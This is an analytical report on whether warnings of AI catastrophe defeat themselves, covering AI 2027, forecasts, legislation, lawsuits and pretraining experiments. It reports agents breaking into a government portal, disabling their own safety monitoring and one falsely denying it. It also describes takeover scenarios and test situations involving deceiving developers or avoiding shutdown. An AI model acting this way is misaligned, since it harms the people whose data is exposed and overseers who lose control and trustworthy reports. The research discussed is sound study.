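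The evidence better supports his claim that information alone often fails to make people act. In the experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, facts about which actions reduce emissions most made people think those actions mattered more, but did not make them more willing to act. Similarly, Evidence Aid's *Factors that influence an individual’s decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (2024) summarizes a review of 49 hurricane studies, which found that people were more likely to leave if they expected to suffer personally, if they saw signs of danger around them, or if officials warned them.

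No study shows that certainty of doom motivates people better than a serious danger they can still avoid, and most of the indirect evidence favours the avoidable danger. That evidence therefore fits Dupuy's 2020 prophet, who announces a future in which people escape the disaster, better than his 2002 prophet. But a warning can also show people both the disaster and the way out in occurring time, where the future is still open.

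## Do warnings of AI catastrophe defeat themselves?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent warning about AI, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which disaster is avoided. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were trying to predict the future accurately, but they also wrote that they hoped what they depicted would not happen.

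Publishing a story about AI catastrophe can affect whether it comes true. Governments may heed it and prevent the disaster, which makes the prediction look wrong. If the predicted year passes without disaster, people may stop listening. Investors and engineers may conclude that the technology is powerful and hurry to build it. AI systems trained on the story may also behave as it describes.

In *La philosophie des catastrophes*, Bourdon (2026) discusses the threat of AI alongside war and the environmental crisis, and asks what philosophers can say about whether the worst is coming. Dupuy has worked on that question for two decades, but few writers seem to have applied his theory of time to AI. The comparisons with his theory below are this report's own.

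### A fork and a conditional

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to build better ones. According to a review in Inference Magazine, human researchers no longer contribute anything by June 2027, and by September AI does all the research. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a government committee has to decide whether to carry on. If it does, the AI eventually wipes out humanity. If it slows down, people keep control of the AI, but only a few of them hold power.

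This is occurring time in its plainest form, a tree with one fork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors call the story "one of many possible futures". In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, explains that they filled in details they considered individually unlikely. For example, they had to say what goals the AI would have, and he recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

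Dupuy would expect readers of *AI 2027* to count on the happier of its two endings. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, discourages this by calling the fatal ending the only realistic one and the other "an exercise in hope" that depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead that institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They predict that everyone on earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They give no date, and the prediction is conditional, although the title sounds like fate. They want governments to make sure that nobody builds a superintelligence, so they too are writing in occurring time.

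Dupuy distrusts conditional warnings, but this one has two advantages over Noah's prophecy. It specifies the act that governments would have to forbid, and a successful ban would not make it false. Its drawback is that a hundred years without superintelligence would not show that it was true.

### When people heed the warning

A warning can ordinarily defeat itself only if somebody acts on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between these messages and their own lives. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also expected little public alarm, predicting that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the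 country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll.

In 2026, however, people began to use the warnings in courts and legislatures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

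On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. An executive who has said this in public will find it hard to claim later, as TEPCO's managers did, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But company lawyers may therefore advise executives to say less.

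Neither the bill nor the lawsuit has stopped any development yet, so no successful warning has yet made the people who gave it look foolish. If a ban did pass and nothing terrible happened, the world would face the town's problem with its dam on a larger scale. Scientists could calculate what would have happened without the ozone treaty, but nobody has a comparable model of what a superintelligence would do.

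Forecasters can at least state what their predictions assume. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their latest revision, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict what will happen "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments slow AI down, the prediction will not have failed. It is conditional, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it includes dates.

The AI Futures Project has also written *AI 2040*, which is much closer to Massé's economic planning. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting it arrive in 2030. *AI 2040* calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction" and presents it as plausible enough to aim for. Dupuy might well approve, since his 2020 prophet also announces a happy future. But Massé's steelmakers gained by following the plan if the carmakers did, whereas a country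 might expect to gain more by secretly breaking an agreement on superintelligence than by keeping it. The negotiators would therefore need inspections as well as a shared picture of the future.

### A date that moves

*AI 2027* has a date in its title that its authors have been explaining since publication. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that Kokotajlo, when the scenario was published, told an interviewer AI would be better than people at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Yet his median forecast had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

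Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. If she names her story after 2027 and the year passes without the event, most people will probably decide that she was wrong, even if her forecast was excellent.

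This soon began to happen. Kokotajlo's median estimate for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software, moved to late 2029. A Guardian headline read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". The AI Futures Project complained that such articles had substantial errors. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* was more careful and noted that Kokotajlo had always denied the scenario was a prophecy.

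In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the median forecast for the automated coder forward to mid-2028 because AI programming had improved faster than they expected. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

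Events have followed the scenario quite closely, though mostly more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated from its numerical predictions that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Some of its political predictions were wrong. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI companies together by mid-2026, but by August the authors saw no sign that it had.

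The November revision followed an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was therefore five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the boldest of them had put the chance of such a speed-up by then below 4%. Within a year, the group had been accused of exaggerating progress and had then underestimated it.

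The evidence on whether warnings lose credibility is mixed. The headlines show that a missed or even revised date can expose a warning to ridicule. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had predicted slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. A warning about AI can regain trust in a way that a warning of nuclear war cannot, because many of its smaller predictions can be checked before the catastrophe.

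People who give earlier dates take a bigger risk. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. If that year passes safely, some critics will treat his warning as a failed prediction, even though he claimed only that a takeover was possible.

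### Founders who believed the warnings

The founders of the leading AI companies had often heard the warnings before they started. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said a year later that AI was his number one risk for the century. Legg and Hassabis had met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that December he and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he announced his own AI company.

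Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Other founders could reason the same way about OpenAI, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry.

Altman's case is awkward for Dupuy because it resembles projected time more closely than either of the 2025 warnings does. Altman treated the arrival of the machine as fixed, and his reaction helped bring it about, much as Keynes's pessimistic firms bring about the slump they expect. Someone who thinks a dangerous machine is inevitable may decide that he had better own it, rather than unite with others against it as Dupuy hopes people will. A founder who thought governments could still prevent the machine would have had more reason to ask them to.

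The race might have happened even without the warnings. Google already had money, computers and a large group of AI researchers. In 2017 some of them published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, as a way to translate text better. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors could see that millions of people wanted to use such systems. The warnings help explain who founded the companies, but commercial demand explains far more of their spending since. Founders who took the danger seriously may also have built safer systems than others would have.

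### Myth, marketing or distraction?

Some critics think the warnings are mainly good for business. A writer at Flux asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning that the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction. One reason, the writer says, is that pointing to a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. By giving these warnings, they also signal to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

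This explains an executive's warning better than it explains Kokotajlo's or Christiano's. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and both men want a pause that would cost the companies a great deal. A speaker's interest in a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. A locksmith profits when he tells you about burglaries in your street, but you can check the police records to see whether he is right.

Other critics call the warnings a myth. Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, argues that talk of a robot revolt repeats a religious view of history as a movement towards a final end, and stops people from understanding the machines they have. He wants to free reason from its "fateful path towards an apocalyptic end". This is almost the reverse of Dupuy's advice to treat the end as fated. Hui also sees a self-fulfilling prophecy in the industry's claim that machines will replace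 people. If students hear that translators have no future, fewer will train, and publishers will have to use machines.

In *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert finds the myth in the 2023 open letter, which raised the prospect of "digital minds" that threaten humanity. Alombert cites the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's 1980 complaint that phrases such as "conscious machine" had turned a scientific model into propaganda and hidden the people who make the decisions. This criticism is valuable however dangerous AI turns out to be. "AI may destroy us" leaves out who is building it and who could stop, and Dupuy's "we" is too broad for the same reason.

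In June 2023, Hui wrote that the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence, is "a misleading and also harmful" myth when people present it as near. METR has since estimated that AI is already speeding up AI research, which makes predictions that the singularity is near much harder to dismiss. The idea's religious ancestry doesn't settle the matter either, since a disaster that resembles a biblical one can still happen.

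The charge of distraction is easier to test. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, the editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing.

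The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference disappeared. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

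This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main worry, because a person can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a parliament that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for other issues.

### Warnings in the training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people have written a lot about treacherous machines. Some researchers fear that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will draw on these descriptions. Oedipus's parents heard the prophecy about him when he was a baby, but here the prophecy helps form the character of its subject.

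Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

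The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They based one situation on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written artificial documents about the situations in the first column of results, but not about those in the second.

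| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results only partly support the fear. Removing discussion of AI improved behaviour, so what people write about AI does seem to matter. But adding many bad examples made behaviour only slightly worse, and no worse in situations the examples didn't cover. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, though bad examples added late in training could have a more lasting effect. The experiment can't show how much harm serious warnings do, because the researchers removed them along with science fiction and everything else about AI.

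Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A developer worried about the influence of *AI 2027* would therefore do better to add such stories to the training data than to ask its writers to keep quiet.

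Experiments on larger models give reason for caution about both the danger and the cure. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to about 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or for maximum profit. They trained one model on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, that fell to 13%.

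The same thing happened in reverse. A model that had read about profit chose it 92% of the time, but only 46% after a similarly small number of examples that favoured the charter. Frightening stories may therefore be as easy to override as reassuring ones. The model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer could not tell which it would choose just by asking it.

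### Do incidents with AI agents keep the catastrophe in view?

In 2026 the public began to hear about unwanted actions by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

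These incidents are more like the false alarm of 1979, which frightened governments, than like Dupuy's accident, ε, which is the catastrophe itself. They have had a similar effect to the false alarm. Australia is planning new rules, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission intends to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

An ordinary view of risk explains this reaction at least as well. Before 2026 a minister could doubt that an AI agent would break into a government system without instructions, and now he knows that one has. He can learn from this without believing that a catastrophe is fated, and engineers can learn from the reports which safeguards failed. But the reports don't show how likely extinction is. Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026) argues that the risks of AI are real but that nobody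 can calculate that probability. A hundred minor break-ins would not make it possible to calculate, and if they did little harm, the public might even become less afraid.

A near-miss can warn people only if they hear about it, and the ones involving Petrov and Arkhipov were long kept secret. Companies are usually the first to know what their agents have done. The Australian government did not learn about the June break-in until September.
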